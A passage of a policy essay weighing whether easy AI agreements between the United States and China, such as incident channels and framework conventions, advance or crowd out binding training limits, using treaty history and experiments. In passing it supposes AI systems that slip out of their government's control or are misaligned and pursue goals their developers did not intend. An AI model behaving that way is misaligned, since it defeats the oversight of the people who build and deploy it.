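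The analysis supports its argument with the AI talks held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and security officials without technical expertise or authority over advanced models ran the talks, and the channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. This is only one case, and the new administration dropped many of its predecessor's policies, including some backed by capable agencies. Asia Society accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental. It is more convincing on the narrower point that, even if Trump and Xi agreed on a threshold for dangerous capabilities, neither could currently name an office able to apply it and make companies comply.

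Governments may not build such offices until they have work for them to do. The United States created its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, almost three years after formal test-ban negotiations had begun. This suggests that starting serious talks about limits could be a better way to get capable agencies than delaying talks until the agencies exist. Asia Society also hopes that the dialogue will push both governments to build them.

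### From testing models to inspecting data centres

The main weakness of the capacity argument is that most of the easy work on AI develops the wrong skills. Testing whether a model helps to design a virus doesn't teach an evaluator how to find a hidden data centre, read its power records or detect tampering with a monitoring device. By contrast, the Group's seismologists worked on the measurements that a test ban would need. If the institutes spend ten years improving their tests, governments will understand advanced models much better but still be unable to check whether a cap on training is being followed.

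Defenders can reply that a cap also needs tests. Because algorithms keep improving, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would allow more dangerous models each year. Someone has to measure how much more dangerous they are before governments can adjust the threshold. The test-ban talks show what can go wrong when negotiators don't know what a limit allows. In 1960 both superpowers accepted in principle a limit at seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales, it later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. The Soviet Union would have unknowingly signed a much stricter limit than the United States.

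This reply justifies work on testing, but that work does not prepare for the register or the inspections. Governments could prepare for them by choosing some early projects according to what a limit would require. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, described earlier, suggest that joint research on verification is among the safer subjects for rivals to share. The Group's history also shows that governments will sometimes prepare for a treaty they have not decided to negotiate. However, they restricted its mandate to seismology for political reasons, and their scientists also had an ordinary reason to want better instruments, which was to study earthquakes. A chip count has no such ordinary purpose, and the suspicion about export controls described earlier could lead China to refuse even a trial.

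## Treaties that start shallow and deepen

Governments can also use a treaty to prepare for later limits. A framework convention sets general aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements, called protocols. Such a convention normally contains objectives, broad duties to act against a problem, and permanent bodies such as a secretariat and a regular conference of the members, according to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024). Usually only states that have joined the convention can join its protocols.

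Treaties that start shallow and deepen apply the easy-first strategy. A government joins while little is at stake, helps draft the limits, and later decides whether to accept them. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) states the premise that dividing the obligations into smaller pieces advances the overall goal. Governments adopted the tobacco convention in 2003 and its first protocol, on illicit trade, in 2012.

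*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) gives several reasons why treaties often deepen after a weak start. Governments may not yet agree that a problem is serious, and joint research can persuade them. They can also try out a rule voluntarily before making it binding. In the late 1980s, governments adopted a voluntary rule that exporters of hazardous chemicals should first get the importing country's consent, and they made it binding in 1998.

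States also need time to trust the bodies that will judge them. By 1970 the European Court of Human Rights had issued only nine judgments, and states could join the underlying convention without accepting the court's authority. Forty years later the court was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, and every member state had accepted its authority. A court can earn trust by deciding cases fairly, even if member states still distrust one another. But most of Bodansky and Diringer's examples are treaties that deepened, so we cannot use them to estimate how often treaties that start weak fail to deepen.

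### Why good compliance can mislead

In the 1990s a group of scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. They concluded that most violations are honest failures, best handled with advice, money and openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. States may therefore comply without the threat of punishment because they have chosen treaties that require little of them.

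Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it changes what states do, compared with what they would have done without it. Bodansky and Diringer use the word more broadly, to include legal force and precision, so a treaty can deepen in their sense without changing anyone's behaviour. In Downs and colleagues' model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Perfect compliance with a small cut is therefore a poor guide to how the same countries would behave under a large one.

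Enforcement can improve compliance with a treaty, as it did with oil pollution at sea. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. For AI, this favours rules about equipment that inspectors can examine in a data centre over rules about how a developer uses it.

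The argument is weakest on the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which required large cuts but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may have been shallower than they looked, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. That is plausible, but one could say something similar about any deep treaty that states complied with, which makes the theory hard to refute. Shallow treaties may also still be useful. The political scientist Oran Young co-wrote a comparison of two databases of environmental agreements, which concluded that the agreements do make a difference.

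### Do shallow treaties become deep?

George Downs later tested the easy-first idea more directly with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). Advocates of the transformational model recommend starting with a treaty that almost every state can accept, because they expect reluctant states to change their minds by taking part. Downs, Danish and Barsoom examined environmental agreements and found little support for the model.

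Their finding counts against premise 3, but this kind of comparison is biased because governments tend to choose framework conventions for disputes that are already difficult. Suppose that direct negotiation produces a deep treaty in 60 per cent of easy disputes and 20 per cent of hard ones, and that starting with a framework convention raises both figures by 10 points. If four-fifths of framework conventions deal with hard disputes and four-fifths of direct negotiations deal with easy ones, 38 per cent of the framework conventions lead to deep treaties, compared with 52 per cent of the direct negotiations. The framework conventions then look less successful even though they improved the odds in both kinds of dispute. The study also predates the Paris climate agreement and much of what followed the ozone treaty.

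Later research has examined which features help a treaty grow. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* identifies 48 kinds of trade provision in 647 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015. Treaties that restricted trade more also gained more amendments and more new members. The study suggests two reasons: companies that gain from the restrictions at others' expense lobby for more, and companies in countries outside the treaty lose sales and press their governments to join.

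However, the number of amendments is only a rough measure of depth. Governments have amended the 1946 whaling convention 70 times, but for decades its quotas did not stop whalers from depleting one species after another. Governments may also put trade restrictions into the treaties they already intend to strengthen. Still, the result suggests that the contents of the first treaty matter, and a framework convention with no restrictions creates no winners to lobby for a protocol.

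### Ozone, acid rain and climate

The best-known framework conventions had very different results.

| | Ozone | European air pollution | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treaty | Vienna, 1985: research and cooperation | Geneva, 1979: monitoring and research | 1992: a non-binding aim for rich countries' emissions |
| First binding limits | Montreal, 1987: halve the use of the main chemicals | Helsinki, 1985: cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent | Kyoto, 1997: targets for rich countries only |
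| Later development | Full phase-out agreed in 1990 | Separate targets for each country in 1994, several pollutants together in 1999 | Paris, 2015: each country sets its own target |
| Main changes after the first treaty | Ozone hole, substitutes, trade measures | Damage to German forests, better models | Cheaper clean energy, but mostly after Kyoto |
| Contribution of the first treaty | A forum and a deadline | Considerable, through shared science | A forum and a deadline |

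The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Some governments had wanted the Vienna convention to limit CFCs. They failed, and the conference instead called for further talks and a protocol by 1987 if possible. As in several of the Cold War cases, the shallow treaty came out of a failed attempt at a deeper one.

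Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had found it with instruments that had been there since the 1950s, so the convention did not lead to the discovery. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies expected new rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones.

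The Montreal Protocol then changed incentives in a way the convention had not. Companies that had lobbied against it developed profitable substitutes, and by the early 1990s they were campaigning for stricter limits. Members also stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. *Using Trade Provisions* cites research crediting this ban with bringing in more countries, but notes that other researchers disagree. Another 151 states joined after the protocol took effect in 1989. Two-thirds of the members can tighten existing limits for everyone, including those that voted against, so no single government can block a change.

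Downs and colleagues thought that even Montreal was shallow at first, citing economists who found that it mostly required cuts countries were already prepared to make. If so, ozone is good evidence that a modest agreement can lead to a demanding one. But that modest agreement, Montreal, had binding limits and a penalty for staying out. Vienna, which is more like a glossary or a dialogue, had neither.

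The air-pollution convention did more to bring about its own protocols. Sulphur from power stations in one country was falling as acid rain in another, but in 1979 governments disagreed about how serious the problem was. Bodansky and Diringer credit the convention's monitoring and research with convincing governments that it was serious. Domestic pressure also mattered in West Germany, which resisted limits until 1982, when reports of dying forests made acid rain a political issue there.

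The first sulphur protocol required the same 30 per cent cut from every member, and several countries were already on course to achieve it. Britain refused to sign. By 1994 scientists could estimate how much acid the soil and lakes in each part of Europe could absorb, and how much came from each country. Governments used a computer model built on this work to negotiate different targets for each country, and this time Britain signed. As with the seismologists who prepared for the test ban, early technical work made a later agreement better. But the process took fifteen years, and emissions were falling partly because communist heavy industry had collapsed and power stations were switching from coal to gas.

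Climate negotiators followed the ozone model. The 1992 convention called for a review of whether its commitments were adequate, and that review led to the Kyoto Protocol within five years. In both cases a deadline in the first agreement helped produce a protocol, but it could not make governments willing to accept that protocol. The United States never ratified Kyoto. By 2010 the protocol covered less than a third of global emissions, and negotiators had failed to agree on a successor.

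Bodansky and Diringer argue that the climate treaties tried to become binding too quickly, before members had time to build trust. Another explanation is cost. Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, but in 1997 no country could replace its coal and oil nearly as cheaply as it could replace CFCs. Kyoto also lacked Montreal's trade measures and set no targets for China or India, so companies in rich countries feared losing business to competitors there. More time to build trust would not by itself have removed these obstacles.

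Under the Paris Agreement, almost every government accepted a duty to set a target and report on it, but each chose its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Green, in *Climate Change Governance*, warns against contrasting Paris too sharply with Kyoto, which also relied on markets and networks. However, the climate treaties became broader and less binding over time on the central question of who must cut emissions and by how much.

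### Making the next step cheaper

Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but objected that nobody knew how to bring about such changes deliberately. Two later theories try to answer that objection.

*A model of dynamic climate governance* (Urpelainen, 2013) assumes that present politics rule out an immediate solution to global warming. It proposes a series of politically feasible "small wins", guided by the "big dream" of a comprehensive agreement. A win is more valuable if it builds the technological or political potential for the next one. A subsidy for solar panels builds both, because manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply and then lobby for stronger climate policy. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by more than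 80 per cent between 2010 and 2020, after Germany had subsidised demand and China had built the factories. Most of this fall came from domestic policy, which did not require either country to trust the other.

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, made a related argument in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020). He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of climate policy. A country that cuts emissions often benefits directly, for example from cleaner air. Some countries value these benefits enough to act alone, and their actions make it cheaper or more attractive for others to follow. The main difficulty is then getting countries to start, more than stopping them from cheating. A loose agreement in which each country sets a target and regularly revises it can be the right tool.

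The theory depends on how much each country that acts lowers the cost for the others. Suppose that ten countries would gain 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 from acting, and that acting initially costs 9.5. Only the first country acts. If each country that acts lowers the cost by 1 for the rest, the second country acts too, and eventually all ten do, without any enforcement. If each lowers the cost by only 0.4, the second country faces a cost of 9.1 for a gain of 9, and the process stops. A shallow treaty can help by sharing technology so that costs fall faster, but it achieves little if costs do not fall.

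### Do limits on AI get cheaper?

Some of the burdens of an AI limit could ease in this way. Inspections would become cheaper and less intrusive as engineers improved the monitoring devices and rehearsed with them, and companies that made the equipment would have a reason to support a wider agreement. By Urpelainen's standard, a jointly tested device for checking what a chip is doing is therefore a much more useful small win than a glossary.

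The main thing a state gives up under a training limit, however, is military or commercial advantage, and this behaves differently. Specialised systems are a partial substitute. Governments could restrict the most general models and still allow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But a general who wants software that can outthink an opponent in any situation would not accept a protein model instead. And when one country holds back, its rival may gain more from pressing on, because the lead is easier to win. In the example above, each country's restraint would then leave the next with more to give up by holding back.

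A limit may also become harder to secure over time. Downs and colleagues note that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons weakened as the weapons became relatively cheaper. Better algorithms will likewise make dangerous AI cheaper to train. Meanwhile, more companies and investors will depend on continued progress. The leading developers might gain from a cap on training that protected them from competitors, but it would give them nothing comparable to the new product DuPont had to sell.

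Hale's theory would fit better if leaders came to see restraint as good for their own country. A government that feared losing control of its own system would have a reason not to build it, whatever its rival did. Evidence of that danger could lead governments to restrict the most dangerous models, as the discovery of the ozone hole led them to restrict CFCs. But the evidence need not come from anything the first agreement set up, just as it did not in 1985.

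Trade measures would be the easiest part of the Montreal model to apply to AI, because few companies can make advanced chips. Members of a treaty could agree to sell chips only to countries that accept inspections. This would put strong pressure on most countries to join, but less on the two that matter most, because the United States controls much of the supply and China is already under American export controls. Offering to relax those controls in return for inspections could make joining attractive to China, but the United States would have to believe that the inspections worked.

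### A framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas see these dangers and still favour a framework convention on AI. It could bring the United States and China into one set of institutions instead of two rival ones. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules for a technology that nobody fully understands, which matters because treaties are very hard to amend. But they warn that governments may treat vague duties as sufficient, and that protocols can be slow. Kyoto and Paris took effect eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention, though the ozone protocol took effect only four months after its own convention.

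They propose a hybrid in which the first treaty would contain specific duties and some means of checking them wherever states already agree, and leave the rest to protocols. The treaty would name the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance. They suggest the duties could include a ban on developing or deploying certain highly advanced systems, such as those that can plan far ahead or may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

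The hybrid clearly improves on an ordinary framework convention because it copies the features that helped at Montreal. But it depends on how much states really agree. Villalobos and Maas point to United Nations resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to a growing view that some types of AI should be prohibited. Governments could vote for such resolutions without giving anything up. A ban on advanced systems would be deep, and Trump's rejection of global regulation in November 2026 suggests that agreement among states does not extend that far. If the hybrid's specific duties cover only what governments already do, it will be a shallow treaty despite the added detail.

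Broad membership is also less useful for AI than for climate. A framework convention attracts many states by keeping the first obligations vague, but a limit on the most capable models mainly needs the United States and China. Downs and colleagues suggest restricting an agreement to states that can accept demanding terms, and Bodansky and Diringer note that the European Union and the Antarctic Treaty both began with small groups and expanded. For AI, this would mean a demanding agreement between those two countries, which others could join later.

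The Council of Europe convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is broad, but Villalobos and Maas note that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed, which together cover most of what a training limit would regulate. Also in 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a wider framework convention with a separate protocol on global security risks, in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

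More recent proposals move away from the two-step model. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier includes its caps on training in the first text. In September 2025 a group of scientists and former political leaders called for enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026, without waiting for a general convention. The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI, which could supply some of the shared research that the air-pollution convention provided, although the panel is not backed by a treaty on AI limits.

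## How an easy agreement can displace a hard one

Skipping a general convention and going straight to red lines makes sense if an easy first agreement would replace the limits that were supposed to follow it. Premise 4 of the easy-first argument is that this does not happen.

An easy agreement crowds out a hard one if negotiating the hard one directly had some chance of success, *h*, and the easy agreement reduces that chance to *h′*. When countries agree on a glossary but never reach a treaty, that does not prove either condition, because the treaty may never have been attainable, or the glossary may not have changed its chances.

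| | Chance of the hard agreement without the easy one | Chance after the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | 20% | 10% |
| Never attainable | 0% | 0% |
| No help | 20% | 20% |

In all three cases, governments will probably sign the easy agreement and never reach the hard one. If an observer starts out thinking the three cases equally likely and then learns that no hard agreement followed, the probability of crowding out is still one third. So evidence for crowding out has to come from the steps by which one agreement might displace the other.

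### When the public thinks the problem is solved

When voters who are alarmed about AI press for limits, their leaders may sign an easier agreement instead and present it as their response. If voters conclude that the problem is being dealt with, campaigns for limits lose supporters, and politicians risk less by refusing them. If this is happening, support for limits should fall soon after the announcement, mainly among people who heard about it.

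David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a similar idea in six experiments on energy policy, published in 2019. The easy measure was a "nudge" in which power companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The hard measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiments, participants read about both measures and then imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could only introduce the tax or do nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers asked about the two measures one after the other and varied the order. The table shows the share of participants who supported the tax, with or without the nudge.

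| Experiment | Tax as the only option, or asked about first | Nudge also an option, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as painful, nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied, general public | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
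| Order varied, second test | 70% | 60% |
| Same test, with the nudge's small effect explained | 70% | 72% |

The falls to 63 and 60 per cent were not statistically significant at the usual level, but the overall pattern is clear. The pension nudge made no difference, so participants were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. More than half of the policy graduates had influenced policy in their jobs, and they reacted much like everyone else.

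Participants generally thought the nudge was at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. When the experimenters explained how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax. Explaining that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. This favours raising the hard issue first, though participants only imagined being policymakers and did not have to negotiate with anyone or risk a failed summit.

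Later studies have produced conflicting results. In *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 1,800 people read about policies aimed either at individual behaviour or at the wider system. Those who read about policies aimed at individual behaviour were more likely to propose such policies themselves and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,200 people in Iran and Australia saw different mixes of lifestyle measures and government policies, and the mix did not change their support for government action.

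Studies of corporate self-regulation are also divided. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) found that modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less supportive of strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A replication described in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found no effect in its full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100.

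These results may be compatible. In the 2019 experiments, everyone in the first tests had read about the nudge, but support for the tax fell only among those who could choose the nudge. Ghasemi and colleagues showed people easy measures without making them choose. An easy measure may therefore weaken support for a hard one most when people see it as a substitute, and only a little when they merely know it exists.

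An easy measure can also make people more willing to accept others. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* reports that, after England introduced a charge for plastic bags, people who came to support it also tended to become more supportive of charges on plastic bottles and excessive packaging. The same link did not appear for a higher fuel tax, which would cost people more and has less to do with waste. The survey does not show that the bag charge caused the change, because some people may have been growing more concerned about the environment anyway.

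The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) thinks this research has little relevance to government. In *The real world of policymaking*, he writes that he has worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knows of no case in which a mild measure stopped a strong one. He finds it more plausible that mild measures alert officials to a problem and build support for stronger ones. His experience is better evidence about government decisions than a survey of hypothetical choices. But if a mild measure had satisfied the public early on, nobody would have drafted a strong one for him to see.

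### Officials have limited time

An easy agreement could also crowd out a hard one without anyone changing their mind. A government has few people who understand both AI and arms control, and if they spend a year on a glossary, they cannot spend it drafting inspection rules. Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) call this kind of crowding out mechanical in *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research*, since policymakers have limited time, attention and money. They assert it as a matter of logic and do not measure it.

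The Cold War evidence is mixed. Desjardins complained that confidence-building measures take as much effort as other ways of managing conflict, which supports the worry that easy agreements displace hard ones. But naval officers negotiated the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea while other officials worked on missiles, so it took little time from the missile talks. The number of agreements therefore matters less than whether they need the same people. Signs of displacement could include staff leaving a draft on limits for another negotiation, or a summit agenda no longer having room for the draft.

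This mechanism is plausible for AI because few people in government have technical expertise. But easy work may save time overall if it produces methods for later limits, as the seismologists' work did for the test ban.

### Rivalry moves to whatever the agreement leaves out

An agreement that restricts one kind of weapon makes the unrestricted kinds more attractive. Each side moves money and engineers into them, and the new programmes gain supporters among generals, manufacturers and politicians, who will resist a wider limit. If an agreement has this effect, spending on the unrestricted kinds should rise faster after the agreement than before it.

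The usual example is SALT I, which in 1972 capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Both superpowers were then working on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States put three warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of the 496 Poseidon missiles in its submarines, so these 1,046 launchers could deliver roughly 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, and the two countries did not agree to cut the number of warheads until 1991.

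SALT I clearly left a large gap, but it is less clear that it made the gap worse. The launcher freeze gave both sides another reason to put more warheads on each missile, but the United States had already tested MIRVs in 1968 and begun to deploy them in 1970, two years before the agreement. The Pentagon's demand for faster work on new submarines and bombers fits the mechanism better, because the Pentagon made it a condition of supporting SALT I.

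A ban on MIRVs may not have been attainable either. In 1970 the United States proposed one with on-site inspections, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing to continue, so it could catch up, and Washington refused. Both proposals failed while SALT I was still under negotiation. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. If he had, the United States might have made a more serious offer, so *h* may have been low mainly because nobody in charge had tried to raise it.

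The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clearer case of rivalry moving elsewhere. It limited battleships but allowed any number of cruisers up to 10,000 tons. The major navies then built cruisers of almost exactly that size, a type that had hardly existed before. Displaced rivalry of this kind can prevent a wider agreement, but it can also lead to one. The cruiser race gave governments a reason to negotiate again, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers.

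A glossary could not have this effect because it does not restrict anyone. The risk is greater for narrow agreements that impose significant restrictions, such as a cap on training. Developers can get better results from an existing model by letting it use more computation for each answer, so a cap on training alone would push investment toward that method, much as a cap on missile launchers encouraged bigger payloads.

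### Institutions that exist to do nothing

In 2020 the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov described "empty institutions", which governments deliberately create without the power to make or carry out policy. In his account, talks on a binding treaty fail, and governments that don't want to admit failure set up a permanent body with broad membership and a vague mandate. When campaigners later demand action, officials can point to the body and say, as Dimitrov put it on the Ecopolitics Podcast, "We don't need anything else."

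Dimitrov's main example is the United Nations Forum on Forests. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments failed to agree on a forest treaty and settled for a non-binding statement of principles. Two temporary bodies then spent the rest of the decade discussing what to do next. In 2000 governments created the Forum, which includes every UN member, and gave it five years to consider the terms for a possible legal framework. They adopted a non-binding instrument in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty. Dimitrov makes a similar argument about the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009.

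An institution shows signs of being empty in this sense when opponents of a binding treaty support it but resist giving it any powers, and when officials cite it as they refuse to negotiate. A weak mandate alone does not make it empty, because a body may start weak and gain powers later. The Forum fits this pattern fairly well. The United States and Brazil opposed a treaty and took part in the Forum, while Canada kept pressing for a treaty.

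Connolly and colleagues use a similar test for companies. They note that the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and argue that businesses that benefit from existing rules are among the biggest supporters of measures aimed at individuals. Sunstein replies that nobody could seriously blame BP's campaign for the lack of a carbon tax. He is right that an opponent's support shows only what the opponent hopes to achieve, and the same is true of governments that support an empty institution.

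The timing also weakens the case that the Forum displaced a treaty. Governments had rejected a forest treaty eight years before they created the Forum. Nor did the Forum stop European governments from opening talks in 2011 on a binding forest agreement of their own, though they failed to agree. The obstacles to a forest treaty were probably strong enough to prevent one without the Forum, though the Forum may have made inaction more comfortable.

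### Talking to gain time

A state can also negotiate because talks delay something it fears, such as sanctions or a rival's build-up. It agrees to meetings and small steps and continues its own programme, while its partner holds back to avoid disrupting the talks. The partner eventually finds that the balance has shifted and the earlier terms are no longer available. A state that is stalling in this way will tend to agree to more talks but not to deadlines, and it will increase its activity in whatever area the interim arrangement does not cover.

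Iran provides unusually direct evidence. In October 2003 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. Hassan Rouhani, then its chief nuclear negotiator, later told an audience in Tehran that Iran had kept installing equipment at a plant in Isfahan during the talks, and that the calm the talks created had helped it finish the work. The plant prepared uranium for enrichment, a step the first agreement had not clearly stopped. The talks also delayed Iran's referral to the UN Security Council until 2006.

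However, the suspension also kept Iran from installing as many centrifuges as it otherwise could have. A tougher line in 2003 might have produced a better agreement or none. Rouhani also had a reason to exaggerate Iran's gains, because he was defending himself against critics at home who accused him of conceding too much.

### Blocked or displaced?

Advocates of easy agreements have a strong general reply, which is that governments usually turn to such agreements when hard ones are blocked. Easy agreements can therefore look harmful even when they do no harm, as with the framework conventions discussed earlier.

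To tell whether a hard agreement was blocked or displaced, we would ideally compare disputes in which it had equally good prospects, but in only some of which an easy agreement came along for an unrelated reason, such as the date of a summit. Such cases are rare, but the order of events within a single dispute can also help. If the hard agreement was blocked, governments should have rejected it or lost interest before the easy one appeared. If it was displaced, it should have had an active mandate, a draft or a willing majority beforehand, and lost support afterwards. Private records are better evidence than public explanations, since a government has reasons to disguise why it gave up. But stated objections can still show whether the easy agreement was part of the argument, as they do for the failed biological-weapons protocol.

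The pension nudge suggests another comparison, between the subject of an easy agreement and an unrelated subject. The agreement should reduce pressure for limits on the first but not on the second. If pressure drops for both, the more likely cause is a general change in the public mood. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a real negotiation on which to try these comparisons, because governments had discussed a complete ban for years before they settled for a partial one.

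A cheap survey could test part of the argument about AI. Researchers could tell a random third of respondents about the US–China incident channel, tell another third about the channel and that it does not restrict development, and tell the rest nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support a cap on training. If support were lower only in the first group, the result would match the nudge experiments. The survey would not show how officials respond to the channel, or how Chinese leaders do, since they depend much less on public opinion.

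### Summits, voluntary commitments and incident channels

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the most detailed recent criticism of AI diplomacy, argues that no major AI power has much reason to want a preventive treaty. The United States could regulate its own developers without one, American officials would distrust any process that China led, and smaller countries have little leverage. Verification would also require access to secrets that the United States and China guard closely. Britain tried to make its AI safety summits permanent, but in Leicht's account other governments had different priorities, and France eventually dropped the focus on safety. On this view, the summits did not displace a treaty, because no treaty was attainable.

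Leicht also doubts that early agreements last. As governments come to see AI as more important, ministers replace technical advisers and reopen earlier compromises. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject and almost failed once politicians realised how much was at stake. If early agreements are this fragile, later ones could not build on them, but they would also do little to block a stronger agreement, since leaders willing to reopen a compromise can also replace it.

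Leicht wrote before the 2026 agreements, which show that Washington is willing to sign something with Beijing. Those agreements contain no limits, so they do not contradict Leicht's main claim. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the dialogue to aim at a binding treaty, so for them, too, it has little to displace.

Voluntary commitments by companies raise a different problem because they can lack independent verification. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, considers a system in which companies set their own standards, as with the promises that leading developers made to the White House in 2023. It rates three methods of verification as blocked under such a system because they need a trusted outsider to vouch for the results, though it adds that an industry could remove the obstacle by setting up independent auditors. A public that treated the promises as equivalent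 to regulation would therefore be overlooking the lack of an outside inspector. Most of the leading American developers had signed, which meets the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out.

The first voluntary promises do not seem to have crowded out binding rules, at least at first. About three months after them, President Biden issued the reporting order that Trump later revoked, and nobody has shown that the promises influenced Trump's decision. California's experience doesn't look like crowding out either, because a strict AI safety bill failed there before a milder law existed. The governor vetoed the strict bill in September 2024 and a year later signed the milder one, which made the largest developers publish safety plans of a kind that several already wrote voluntarily.

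*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) models a race between developers who can choose to make binding safety agreements. The agreements produced good outcomes in every version of a short race studied, but the model includes punishment for developers who break their promises. Although developers join voluntarily, this is not an easy agreement in the sense used here, because someone has to detect breaches and impose penalties.

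So far there is little sign that either government is using AI talks to gain time. Stalling works only if the other side holds back during the talks, and the United States did not hold back on chip controls. If a future American government relaxed those controls or delayed a demand for inspections to protect the talks, stalling would become more attractive.

The incident channel may pose a greater risk of crowding out limits later than now. In the earlier example, an easy agreement was worth signing unless it lowered the chance of limits by more than two percentage points. If that chance is only 1 per cent today, the channel cannot lower it by that much. But Leicht expects serious agreements to follow crises, and a frightening accident might raise the chance to 30 per cent. If leaders could then cite the existing channel as evidence that the system had worked, and this reduced the chance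 by a tenth, the loss would be three points.

The channel could also make a harder agreement more likely. Officials who had used it to handle several alarming failures would know more about the danger than other officials, and might argue for limits. Much would depend on whether they could share what they knew. If the channel were confidential, only a few people in each government would learn what was reported through it, while legislators and voters would know only that it existed and might find that reassuring.

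The nudge experiments suggest the simple precaution of saying plainly how little an easy agreement does. The two governments could state in the text that the channel does not slow AI development or make any system safer to build. They could also set a date for discussing limits, as the ozone negotiators did. Leaders who wanted the channel to avoid that discussion would have an obvious reason to leave out both the statement and the date.

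## The 1963 test ban as first step and as substitute

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests for almost five years when they agreed to a partial one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The three governments promised in its preamble to keep negotiating until all tests had ended, but they set no date, and a treaty banning all tests wasn't finished until 1996. The 1963 treaty may have been a first step towards the complete ban or the reason it took so long.

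### Fallout and the talks in Geneva

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers expected. Radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (National Security Archive, 2003). The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

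Protests spread, and President Eisenhower complained privately in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt that August, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. After a last rush of tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped for nearly three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed with underground tests two weeks later.

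### Three inspections or seven

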